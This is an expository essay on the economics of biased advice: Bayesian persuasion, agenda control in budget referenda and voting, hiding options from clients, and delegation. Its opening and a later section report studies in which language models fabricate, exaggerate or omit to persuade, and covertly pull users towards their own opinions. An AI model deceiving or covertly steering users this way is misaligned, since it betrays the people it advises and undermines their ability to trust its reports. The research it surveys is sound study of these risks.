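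The benchmark also gave the models very little to hide, since the state was a single number. In *Verification Required* (2026), language models played a richer persuasion game. One model relied heavily on omission, which made receivers more sceptical. Another did well in a small version of the game by fabricating and exaggerating, but receivers caught it more often in a larger version. Fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply when the credibility constraints were removed for one pair of models, so that lying carried effectively no penalty.

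Another gap is that the benchmark stated the bias in the prompt and let the receiver learn to correct for it, whereas an ordinary user may not know there is any bias. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that every model tested pulled users who disagreed with it towards its own opinions without saying so, depending on how they framed their questions. Other language models did the scoring, and the researchers had not checked those models' errors against human ratings. One model did disclose its position in about half of its critical replies, but still argued for it. The models' positions differed from vendor to vendor, so a user who suspected a bias would still have to find out its direction.

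## Choosing the evidence through Bayesian persuasion

Crawford and Sobel's adviser gains nothing from his bias, because he can say what he likes and his client knows it. He would do better if he had to report the truth but could choose what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) shows how much an adviser can achieve this way when the decision-maker is fully rational and knows the adviser's aims.

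In Bayesian persuasion, the adviser is called the sender and the decision-maker the receiver. Both start with the same belief about the state of the world, the prior. The sender commits to an investigation before either knows the result. The receiver sees which investigation he chose and what it found, uses Bayes' rule to turn her prior into a new belief, the posterior, and then does what is best for her given that belief.

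### The prosecutor and the judge

A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She thinks convicting the innocent and freeing the guilty are equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she does what the prosecutor wants.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, and he must by law report the full outcome.

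If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he settles the question every time, she convicts 30% of defendants. His best investigation lies in between and produces one of two reports, with these probabilities:

| | Report says "innocent" | Report says "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is innocent | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Defendant is guilty | 0 | 1 |

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and all of them get a "guilty" report. So do three-sevenths of the 70 innocent ones, another 30. A defendant with a "guilty" report is therefore guilty with probability 30/60, or 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

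Half of those convictions are mistakes, so she gets 30 cases in 100 wrong. With no investigation, she would have acquitted everyone and also got 30 wrong, by freeing the guilty. The investigation clears 40 innocent people beyond doubt, and full use of the facts would have prevented every mistake. But the prosecutor gets the whole gain, and she is no better off than she would have been without an investigation.

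He cannot improve on this. If the investigation flagged a few more innocent people, a "guilty" report would leave her probability of guilt below 0.5, and she would acquit everyone. If it flagged fewer, he would lose convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features of the example hold quite generally. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is right. When she takes one he likes better, she is usually on the verge of choosing something else.

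By the test for capture, the prosecutor has considerable control. If he wanted correct verdicts, he would establish the truth in every case, and the judge would convict 30% of defendants. If he wanted acquittals, he would investigate nothing, and she would convict nobody. Changing his goals alone can therefore move the conviction rate between 0 and 60%. The rate also depends on her goals. If she thought a wrongful conviction was nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she would convict only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, and he could get convictions in at most 33% of cases (0.3 divided by 0.9). He would have to investigate more accurately to meet her higher standard, but judged by her own goals, she would still do no better than if she acquitted everyone.

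### The concave closure

Bayes' rule puts one constraint on the sender, which is that the receiver's posteriors must average out to her prior. In the example, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A judge who expected an investigation to leave her more convinced of guilt on average ought to be more convinced already. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint. For any spread of posteriors with the right average, some investigation produces it, so the sender can forget about subpoenas and choose the posteriors directly. His best expected payoff is

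*V*(*μ*₀) = max Σ *τ*(*μ*) *v̂*(*μ*), subject to Σ *τ*(*μ*) *μ* = *μ*₀

Here *μ*₀ is the prior, *τ*(*μ*) is the probability that the receiver ends up with posterior *μ*, and *v̂*(*μ*) is the sender's expected payoff when the receiver acts on that posterior.

A graph of *v̂* against *μ* shows the solution. For the prosecutor, the graph is a step, at 0 until *μ* reaches 0.5 and at 1 from there on. An investigation with two possible results corresponds to two points on this graph, and its expected payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line between them. The most he can get is the height at the prior of the concave closure, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never dips below the graph. Here the closure is a straight line from 0 up to the corner of the step, and flat after that. At a prior of 0.3, the closure is at 0.6 and the graph is at 0, so he gains 0.6 from persuasion.

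The sender gains nothing from persuasion where there is no gap. If the prior were already 0.5 or more, the judge would convict without an investigation, and the prosecutor could only lose by ordering one. If the sender's graph is concave throughout, he does best to reveal nothing. He also gains nothing if no information he could share would make the receiver act more to his liking.

How much a sender can gain depends heavily on the kind of decision the receiver makes. Suppose a client puts whatever proportion of her savings she expects to be right into shares, and her adviser earns a commission in proportion to that amount. His graph is a straight line. He can make her buy more sometimes, but only by making her buy less at other times, so the average does not change. If he instead earns a fixed fee when she buys a particular fund, she faces a yes-or-no choice like the judge's, and he can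 gain as the prosecutor does. When the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions, a sender who has anything to share almost always gains something, though the gain may become very small as the list grows.

Commitment can also help the receiver. The graph for Crawford and Sobel's adviser bends upwards, so he would reveal everything if he could commit, and both he and his client would be better off. But Kamenica and Gentzkow note that bringing the two parties' preferences closer can reduce the information the sender provides.

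### What happens without commitment

The prosecutor needs the judge to believe that he will report an "innocent" result when he gets one. If he could write the report himself, he would write "guilty" every time, and she would ignore him and acquit everyone, as in the worst case of cheap talk.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption of commitment with examples. Under the Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A school that adopts coarse grades commits itself to telling employers less than it knows. The results also hold if the sender can hide findings but not fake them, as long as the receiver knows which investigation he ran. If the sender cannot commit, the model still gives an upper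 limit on what he can gain by communicating.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that a company may do just as well as if it had committed, even if it investigates in secret and could run ten trials and publish the best one. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer adopts it only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. With full commitment, the company could get her to adopt two-thirds of the time.

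Now suppose the company runs its trials in private and shows her one result. She does not know how many trials it can run. After each one, it has a one-half chance of being able to run another, so the average is two. It uses a trial that a good product always passes and a bad one passes 20% of the time. If she knew there had been only one trial, a pass would make her 83% sure that the product is good. But she allows for failures she has not seen. Across all possible numbers of trials, a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so seeing a pass makes her 75% sure, and she adopts. The company again succeeds two-thirds of the time. Her scepticism forces it to use a stricter trial but does not give her any of the gain.

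This result requires that the company can always run at least one trial and cannot forge the outcome. The customer must also have some response, such as refusing to buy, that leaves the company no better off than under commitment. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) find a result less favourable to the sender in a related model, where he publicly commits to one experiment and can then run others in private. He cannot get the full commitment payoff if he could gain by hiding some of the results and the receiver is unsure enough about how many more experiments he can run.

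Hasani Balyani and colleagues think cheap talk is the better framework for deployed language models, which usually give advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. Training a model before the conversation starts is a kind of commitment by the developer, but it would work like the prosecutor's only if users could find out what the model had learned to report and omit.

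### What the receiver knows

The model also assumes that both parties start from the same prior. Suppose the prosecutor's opening speech raises the judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.4, although the true rate is still 0.3. She would still acquit without an investigation, but he can now flag two-thirds of the innocent instead of three-sevenths. She will then convict about 77% of defendants and get 47% of cases wrong, compared with 30% if she acquitted everyone. A rational judge with the right prior can never do worse by listening.

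*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds this step to the theory. The sender first picks a framing, such as an advertising slogan, which shifts the receiver's starting belief without carrying any evidence about the particular case, and then commits to a signal. Finding the best framing for a fixed signal is computationally hard, and a small mistake about what receivers will believe can leave the sender much worse off. These problems are less severe when the sender chooses the framing and signal together. In a case study on a clothing brand, language models searched for slogans and also estimated how customers would react to them, so the receivers were models too.

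A receiver can protect herself by knowing something that the sender doesn't. Suppose the judge has seen a document that the prosecutor has not, and that half the time it moves her probability of guilt to 0.4 and half the time to 0.2. If he flags two-thirds of the innocent, she will convict on a "guilty" report only when the document has moved her to 0.4, and he wins convictions in 40% of cases. If he flags just a quarter of them, she will convict on a "guilty" report whatever the document showed, and he wins 47.5%. He therefore chooses the stricter investigation, and her mistakes fall from 30% to 17.5%. When she is at 0.4, she gets a more reliable report than he needed to persuade her. If he found out what the document showed, he could tailor the investigation to it, and convictions would return to 60% and mistakes to 30%.

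The judge also has to know how the prosecutor designed the investigation. If she took every "guilty" report as proof, he could order an investigation that flagged everybody, and she would convict all 100 defendants. Some recent experiments gave participants part of this knowledge. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect, while "Sponsored" labels appeared insufficient in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Such notices reveal only a motive. The judge in the model also knows how often the investigation flags innocent people, which she needs to work out how strongly a "guilty" report indicates guilt.

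### Laboratory tests

In *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, Nguyen (2017) turned the prosecutor's problem into a card game. Each sender had two red cards and three blue ones, and placed each card in a red or a blue envelope. The receiver saw how the sender had filled the envelopes. A computer then drew one envelope, and the receiver guessed the colour of the card inside. The receiver earned a point for a correct guess, and the sender earned one if the receiver guessed red.

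The boldest plan is to put both red cards and two of the blue ones into red envelopes. A red envelope then leaves the receiver indifferent, and in the model she guesses red. In *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion"*, Lu (2017) reports that indifferent receivers actually guessed red only about 60% of the time. At that rate, the sender would get a red guess in about 48% of draws. If he put only one blue card in a red envelope, he could expect a red guess in 60%. A real prosecutor would likewise need to leave a margin for judges who don't convict on even odds.

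In the main sessions, with 84 students, receivers guessed as the theory predicts in 91% of rounds. Senders found their task harder. In pilot sessions they had six plans to choose from and 16 paid rounds, and their choices looked random. In the main sessions they had four plans, 80 rounds and a running record of what each plan had earned, and by the end about 70% chose the best one. Lu estimates that about half of the senders settled on the best plan, a quarter settled on another, and the rest never settled. A firm that sells to thousands of clients routinely gets feedback like the senders' running record.

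In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied how strongly a sender was bound to his announced plan. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if she guessed red. The sender first announced how often he would send each message for each colour. He then saw the ball and, unless he was fully committed, could secretly change his plan. The message followed the announced plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session, and both players knew this probability. In half of the sessions the sender could lie, and in the other half he could only tell the truth or send a blank message. The subjects were 384 students at New York University.

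Commitment should increase the information senders convey when they can lie, because without it nobody believes them, but reduce it when they can withhold the truth and cannot lie. In the second case, an uncommitted sender who sees a red ball will show it, so the receiver takes silence to mean blue and learns everything. A committed sender can promise to keep quiet about every red ball and half of the blue ones, so that the receiver is willing to guess red when the sender is silent.

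The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would have made from the senders' messages. It is 0 if the messages were useless and 1 if they always revealed the colour.

| | 20% commitment, predicted | 20% commitment, observed | Full commitment, predicted | Full commitment, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can lie | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Sender can only keep quiet | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

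Both changes go in the predicted direction, but the drop in the second row is only about a quarter of the predicted size. Senders clearly understood the purpose of commitment. At 80% commitment, those who could lie announced plans with a correlation of 0.43, then secretly revised them, lowering it to 0.02. Receivers understood it too. When the announced plan made a "red" message credible, they guessed red 40 percentage points more often under full commitment, but only 6 points more often at 20%.

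With full commitment, the two figures should have been equal. In the working-paper version, Fréchette and colleagues (2019) trace much of the gap to "commitment blindness": some senders planned as if nothing bound them. If they could lie, they always said red, and if they couldn't, they showed every red ball. A rule against false statements therefore protected receivers better than the theory predicts, because many senders missed the chance to gain by staying silent, which a sender who had worked through the theory would take.

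In the experiment in *Incentives or Persuasion?*, choosing what the other party learned worked better than paying them to act. People seemed to hold out for more when offered money.

Receivers might also learn to hold out against persuasion. Lu mentions that some of Nguyen's receivers may have tried to punish senders who chose uninformative plans. A receiver loses nothing by refusing when the sender has left her indifferent. If the judge could bind herself to convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, while still caring equally about both kinds of mistake, the prosecutor would have to run the stricter investigation, and the judge's mistakes would fall from 30 to about 3 in 100. But to keep her word, she would have to acquit when a report put the probability at 0.6, even though she would then rather convict.

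### Language models as senders

*Information Bargaining* (2025) treats persuasion as a negotiation in which the sender's advantage comes partly from making the first proposal, not only from what he knows. It used language models as both senders and receivers. The researchers tried five models and kept the two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose answers matched the known theory closely enough. Across a range of long-term persuasion settings, these two behaved much as they did in long-term bargaining, which supports the view of persuasion as bargaining. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) also uses models on both sides, and looks for good strategies by repeatedly improving each model's prompts.

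*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) measured how far language models could shift the stance of a small receiver model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a debating claim. Stance was scored on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. DeepSeek-R1 shifted it by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds, while GPT-4o shifted it by 0.06 and 0.62. Reinforcement learning raised the three-round shift achieved by a much smaller persuading model from 0.21 to 0.38, and most of the improvement carried over to other receivers. Current models are far more capable than any of these. Forty-five people rated whether the receiver's changes of mind were reasonable, but no model tried to persuade them.

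DeepSeek-R1 probably did not get its results by Bayesian persuasion. If the receiver is a Bayesian with the right prior, and its stance rises in even steps with its belief, a sender can gain from the jumps between stances, but always by less than one point on average. A shift of 1.27 points means that the receiver started out too sceptical of these claims, or that the arguments moved it further than the evidence warranted.

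A sender in conversation usually has no investigation to commit to, so in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models describe their own reliability. A model selling a car might tell the buyer that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance that the seller is lying. The buyer can put this figure into Bayes' rule. In 1,000 scenarios, DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate in persuading a model that knew the theory was 98% when its message included the calculation, 38% with ordinary rhetoric and 21% with a simple appeal.

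But the seller's stated rate of lying is itself cheap talk. Nothing guarantees that the 80% is true, and a careful buyer would ask why she should believe it. The receivers do not seem to have been this careful. In a separate test, messages with correct calculations persuaded 80% of the time and those with wrong ones 56%, but messages with calculations irrelevant to the decision still persuaded 75% of the time. Much of the effect may come from the appearance of mathematics. In a blind comparison, 25 AI researchers preferred the Bayesian messages 63% of the time. Some said the calculations lent the messages authority even when they had not fully checked the math. However, the researchers were only judging messages and had no decision of their own to make.

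People made the decisions in the second experiment of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). The persuaders, who were either people or o3, chose which facts to disclose. o3 disclosed about four per game, and the human persuaders fewer than two. The human persuaders succeeded 34% of the time, although what they disclosed would have persuaded a perfectly rational program in only 2% of games. Their targets must have been responding to something besides the disclosed facts, yet they did as well as the program would have in 81% of games and better in nearly all the rest.

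## Choosing the options through agenda control

The prosecutor decides what the judge will learn, but both know that the judge can only convict or acquit. By contrast, the client who saw three funds out of forty did not know all her options.

In political science, the agenda setter is whoever decides which options go before a decision-maker. Much of the theory comes from studies of voting, where it is easy to see who may make proposals and who may only vote yes or no.

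### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local budgets that voters settle by referendum. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to the reversion point, a level that the law fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's budget.

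In the simplest case, a single voter wants to spend *v* and minds overspending as much as underspending. If the reversion point *q* is below *v*, she will accept anything up to 2*v* − *q*, which is as far above her ideal as *q* is below it. The superintendent knows this and wants the largest budget he can get, so he proposes 2*v* − *q*. If *v* is 50, he gets 60 when *q* is 40 and 90 when *q* is 10.

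In both cases she is no better off than if she had voted no, just as the judge was no better off for the prosecutor's investigation. The superintendent takes the whole gain from the agreement. He can't do this if *q* is already at or above what she wants, because she would then reject any increase.

A superintendent who shared her goals would propose 50 whatever the reversion point was, and one who wanted to spend as little as possible would propose nothing and leave spending at *q*. By the test for capture, then, his goals alone can move the outcome anywhere between *q* and 2*v* − *q*, a range of 20 points when *q* is 40 and 80 points when *q* is 10. Her goals matter too. If *q* is 40 and her preferred budget rises from 50 to 55, the approved budget rises from 60 to 70, twice the increase she wanted.

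Romer and Rosenthal prove the general result for many voters, whose tastes need not be symmetric. As long as the reversion point is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the approved budget and can increase it. One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one the voters will approve. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the state of the old one, provided the old one was worth replacing. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a new one so expensive that all of them would have preferred a cheaper one.

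The setter need not be cynical. Romer and Rosenthal's assumption that he wants the largest possible budget comes from William Niskanen's theory of bureaus, but they describe the typical setter as a professional who may sincerely believe that his service matters to the community. He may also want a specific budget rather than the largest possible one. If he wants 70, he will get it when *q* is 10, but he must settle for 60 when *q* is 40.

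### When the fallback gets worse

An agenda setter therefore gains as the principal's fallback worsens. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a bill, then before Congress, that would have made federal agencies justify their programmes from a base of zero at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to eliminate waste. Romer and Rosenthal thought it might strengthen agencies whose work nobody wanted to lose, because an overworked committee could end up choosing between the agency's proposed budget and no budget. They suggested that a guaranteed budget above zero would control spending better.

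The model also suggests that an adviser can push a client further from her own goals once she can no longer manage without him, although Romer and Rosenthal did not test this inference. Suppose a client looked after her own savings reasonably well before she hired an adviser, so that her fallback was 40. Twenty years later she has forgotten how, and her fallback is 10. Neither her goals nor his have changed, but the most extreme plan she would accept has gone from 60 to 90. This can happen even if his advice was excellent throughout, because her reliance on it lowers the fallback.

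The inference holds only if the adviser knows how badly his client would manage alone, and if she has nobody else to turn to. If she could easily switch to another adviser, her fallback would be that adviser's plan. He must also be willing to risk her rejecting the offer and leaving, which is less likely if she is a valuable client.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's constitution provided a good test because it based each school district's reversion point on a figure from 1916, raised by 6% a year. Superintendents could not change the reversion point, and it varied widely between districts. In many districts it was too low to run the schools, and in a few the schools closed for several months after voters rejected a budget.

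In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) analysed 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. After allowing for incomes, tax shares and the number of children per family, they found that budget proposals were 14.3% higher in districts with a fallback just below that level than in those with a fallback just above it. The standard error was about five percentage points.

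Above $211, however, proposals rose somewhat with the fallback, whereas 2*v* − *q* would fall. Ladha and colleagues note that, in theory, proposals could move either way when the superintendent is unsure who will vote. Their results support the claim that the threat of closed schools raises budgets, but not the simple formula over its whole range.

Some of that threat depended on what voters did not know. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, and voters behaved as if this money did not exist. Their ignorance had two effects:

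- Districts could add the state money to a budget that voters had approved without counting it, which increased proposed spending by roughly 30%.
- The fallback looked worse than it was. If voters had known about the state money, nearly every district would have been above the $211 line.

So superintendents in a substantial number of districts benefited because voters overestimated the threat of closure. The voters would have been safer knowing what would happen if they said no, even if they had learned nothing more about the proposal itself.

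Voters did sometimes reject a proposed budget. Ladha and colleagues estimate that asking for $50 per student too much would have cut the "yes" vote in an average district from 53.5% to 44.6%, and 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. But the second proposal was usually little or no lower. Of the 42 districts, 16 made the same proposal again, three asked for more, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. All 42 passed a budget by the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues suspect that turnout rose among parents who feared a school closure, and that some opponents changed their minds as a closure came nearer.

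Districts with low fallbacks may have differed from the rest in ways the estimates did not account for. A later rule change avoids part of this problem. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for large budgets by using the fallback as a threat.

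District size also seems to matter. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon from 1981 to 1986, finds that large districts used inadequate fallbacks and implicit threats of closure to get more than voters wanted to spend. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found a similar difference among 544 districts in New York, where large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers and small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps voters in a small district know more about the schools, or can more easily complain to the superintendent.

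### Congress and the president's veto

American presidents face take-it-or-leave-it offers too. Congress writes the annual spending bills, and the president can veto a bill but cannot amend it. If they fail to agree by the start of the financial year, Congress passes a stopgap bill. By long custom, the stopgap lets an agency keep spending at last year's rate or at the rate in the new spending bill, whichever is lower.

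Kiewiet and McCubbins show in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* that the veto is useful only to a president who wants to spend less than Congress does. Suppose the median member of Congress wants to give an agency $100 million, and the agency would get $80 million in stopgap funding if the president vetoed its bill. A president who wants $120 million will get $100 million, because a veto would only leave the agency with less. A president who wants $85 million would accept anything up to $90 million, so Congress will send him a bill for $90 million, provided he has enough allies in Congress to sustain a veto. In data on 43 federal programmes and agencies since the Second World War, presidents' requests did have much more influence on budgets when they asked for less than Congress wanted.

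The officials who draft the stopgap bills have their own reasons for keeping the figure low. A senior House Appropriations Committee staff member told Kiewiet and McCubbins that a higher figure might lead an agency to hire people for work that it would have to stop once the regular bill passed. Civil service rules make it hard to lay those employees off.

The custom also restrains the committee. By law, an agency's funding falls to zero if no bill passes, so a committee prepared to let this happen could demand almost anything. Kiewiet and McCubbins describe the formula as an insurance policy that protects the president and ordinary members of Congress from extortion. They doubt that a threat of zero funding would usually be believed anyway, because most committee members would hate to carry it out.

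Congress has its own mandate from voters and is not the president's adviser, so a president who loses these contests has not been captured by an agent. But the case shows that a right of refusal does little for someone who wants more than the other side offers.

### The order of votes

An agenda setter who faces a group may not need a bad fallback. Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Members disagreed strongly about the few hundred fleets still under consideration, and the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that controlling the agenda alone can, in some circumstances, determine a group's decision. They did not yet know how wide the range of circumstances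 was or exactly what the influence depended on.

An example from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, shows one way it can work. Suppose that a club has three voting members, who rank four possible fleets like this:

| Member | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

The club already owns fleet Z, and the chair, who sets the agenda but has no vote, wants W. Every member prefers Z to W, so he would lose unanimously if he proposed W first. Instead, he first proposes Y, which members 2 and 3 prefer to Z. He then proposes X, which members 1 and 2 prefer to Y, and finally W, which members 1 and 3 prefer to X. Each proposal wins a majority, so the club ends up with W.

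McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that groups are generally open to this when the options differ in several respects, such as the number of aircraft, their size and their cost. Starting from almost any option, a setter can reach almost any other through a series of proposals, each of which beats the previous one in a majority vote. The final option can even be one that everyone likes less than some alternative, as in the club. McKelvey assumes only that preferences are continuous, so that tiny changes in an option never cause a jump in how much anyone likes it, and that no two voters have the same preferences over even a small region of options.

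The members in this example vote as if each vote were the last. They would do better by looking ahead if the chair had to announce all his proposals in advance, since the best he could then get is X. But Ali and colleagues show that he can still get W from far-sighted members if there are three rounds and he can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. If the members reject Y in the first round, the two remaining rounds are enough to take them from Z to Y and then to X. If they accept Y, they will end up with W. Members 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. All three would rather keep Z, but they cannot trust one another to keep rejecting proposals, because members 2 and 3 would vote for Y in the last round.

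None of this works on a single person with consistent preferences. If she trades Z for Y, Y for X, and X for W, each time because she likes the new option better, she must like W better than Z. No series of proposals can leave her with something she likes less than what she started with. The circle in the club exists only because a different pair of members forms the majority each time. The results of Ali and colleagues likewise do not extend to voting rules that give any one voter a veto, and a lone principal always has a veto. A superintendent facing one voter can still move her from 10 to 90, but no series of proposals will move her to 91.

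Real people are not perfectly consistent. A single client might compare one pair of funds by their fees and the next by their past returns, and end up preferring fund A to B, B to C, and C to A. An adviser who chose the order of the comparisons could then have some of the chair's power over her.

### Hiding the moderate options

The voter in the referendum knows that a budget of 50 is possible but cannot vote for it. A client who has never heard of the option that suits her best is in a weaker position than that voter. A decision-maker's awareness set is the set of options she knows about, and an adviser can choose how far to enlarge it.

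Suppose a client wants to buy a bond but knows little about them, and a five-year bond would suit her best. Her adviser earns more on longer bonds and would like her to buy an eight-year one, so his bias is three years. If he shows her every bond, she will take the five-year one. If he shows her only bonds of up to two years and bonds of eight years or more, the best ones left are the two-year and the eight-year bond. Both are three years from what she needs, so she has no reason to refuse the eight-year bond. If he also leaves out the two-year bond, she will prefer the eight-year one.

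This follows a model in *Limited Awareness and Financial Intermediation* (Auster and Pavoni, 2022). The adviser gets exactly what he wants without lying or making threats. A cheap-talk adviser cannot move a rational client's choices in his favour on average, but this adviser moves her choice by the full amount of his bias. Her goals still roughly determine which bond she buys, but he adds three years. If a four-year bond suited her best, he would hide everything between one year and seven, and she would buy the seven-year bond.

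She cannot undo this trick by putting half her money in a two-year bond and half in an eight-year bond, because she would not get all of it back in five years. With shares, she could undo a similar trick by splitting her money between a cautious fund and a risky one. Auster and Pavoni add that many funds require a large minimum investment, which also makes mixing harder.

The same thing can happen when the principal lets the agent choose within limits. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, give the example of a manager who buys equipment for a company from a list of approved products. Suppose machines range in power from 0 to 100, and the manager is equally likely to want any level in that range. He will find out what each job requires, and he always wants a machine ten points more powerful than the one the company would choose.

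If the company knew about every machine, it would do best to approve all those up to 80 and let the manager pick. On the most demanding jobs, where he wants more than 80, he wants 90 on average, so the company wants 80 on average. But before the company draws up the list, the manager tells it about all the machines except those between about 72 and 88. If the company doesn't approve the 88, these jobs will get a 72, which is eight points too low for it on average. If it does, they will get an 88, which is eight points too high. The company is indifferent, and in the model it then does what the manager prefers and approves the 88. If losses are measured by the squared distance from each side's preferred machine, his expected loss is about two-thirds lower than if the company had known about every machine, and the company's is about a tenth higher.

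For some jobs the manager would have liked a 76 and now has to accept a 72. That loss is small because the 72 is close to what he wanted, and he gains much more on the demanding jobs. He hides more when his bias is larger.

His trick relies on the company being unable to name what it does not know. If the company could describe every possible machine and was unsure only which were on sale, it could approve "anything up to 80", and hiding the machines in the middle would not get the 88 approved in this way. This seriously limits the trick when the options lie on an obvious scale. Anyone who saw two-year and eight-year bonds might well ask about five-year ones. An option that differs in kind, such as a type of account the client has never heard of, is easier to hide. In Italian household surveys from 1995 and 1998, which Auster and Pavoni cite, about 65% of people knew of stocks and only half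 knew of mutual funds.

Auster and Pavoni also collected their own data from about 1,400 Italian retail investors, who described their dealings with financial firms between 2007 and 2017. An index based on 17 questions measured how much each investor knew about financial markets and products. Investors who knew less reported that firms had offered them fewer products and a more extreme menu. They also bought riskier, more exotic products that were harder to sell. These patterns remained after controls for wealth, income, education and willingness to take risks.

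The patterns fit the theory, but the survey did not record what the firms left out. Investors who know little may forget some of the products they saw, or may find an ordinary menu extreme because the products are unfamiliar. A firm might also show beginners a short list to avoid confusing them, though this would not explain why the products on it were extreme.

### How a principal can limit the setter

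The right to amend a proposal would end the superintendent's advantage, since the voter would change 60 to 50. The same right would not help the client choosing bonds unless she knew that five-year bonds existed. Even in a budget vote, the person who amends has to know that the cheaper version would work.

A principal can also ask for more options later. In Auster and Pavoni's model, the company can commit to letting the manager propose more machines after he has seen the job. For any given initial list, they find conditions under which this rule always benefits the company, because the company can reject proposals that look bad. But the rule also gives the manager less reason to disclose machines at the start, and he can hold them back until the job gives him a good case for them. The company will accept many of these proposals because it does not know what else he could have suggested.

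If the company lists the machines its agent may not buy, instead of those he may, he has no reason to tell it about machines that aren't on the list, because he is already allowed to buy them.

Repeated dealings let a principal refuse a bad offer and wait for a better one, which works best when there is no deadline. Ali and colleagues cite models in which a group can reconsider its decision forever, and the setter has much less power in these than when voting must stop on a known date. In Oregon, the school year provided a deadline. A setter without a natural deadline gains by inventing an excuse for one.

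A principal can also punish a setter who exploits his position, but people may be reluctant to. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a known series of proposals in an order set by a chair. Chairs chose orders that favoured themselves, yet the other members punished them only weakly. The chairs reciprocated other members' support more often than ordinary members did, which seems to have made the others somewhat more tolerant of them.

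A principal who searches for options herself can improve her fallback and reduce what the adviser can hide. She does not need to find every option. In the bond-sale model, a client who already knows about five-year bonds will buy one, and the adviser gains nothing by hiding the rest. If she knows only about a six-year bond, he will still not mention the five-year one, but she will buy the six-year bond instead of an eight-year one.

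## When deferring to a more capable adviser is rational

A client who searches for her own options, or who discounts what a biased adviser tells her, protects her control over the decision, but she may do better to give that control up. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares a principal who asks a better-informed agent for advice with one who lets the agent decide. The principal does better to let the agent decide as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

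### Handing over the decision

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a client whose adviser has a bias of eight points (*b* = 0.08) expects to lose about 0.026 if she asks for his advice and then decides herself. If she lets him decide, she loses 0.0064, about a quarter as much.

Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, split the principal's loss into two parts. She loses information when she remains unsure about the state, and she loses control when the decision differs from the one she would have made with the information she has. If she asks for advice, she keeps full control but loses a lot of information, whereas if she delegates, she loses a little control and no information.

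The case for delegation gets stronger as the adviser's bias, *b*, shrinks. When *b* is small, the client's expected loss is about *b*/3 if she takes advice and decides herself, and *b*² if she delegates. At *b* = 0.01, these losses are 0.0033 and 0.0001. Advice becomes worthless once *b* reaches 0.25, but she should still let the adviser decide until *b* is about 0.29, which is also her typical error with no advice. So in this example, she should delegate whenever his bias is smaller than the error she would typically make alone.

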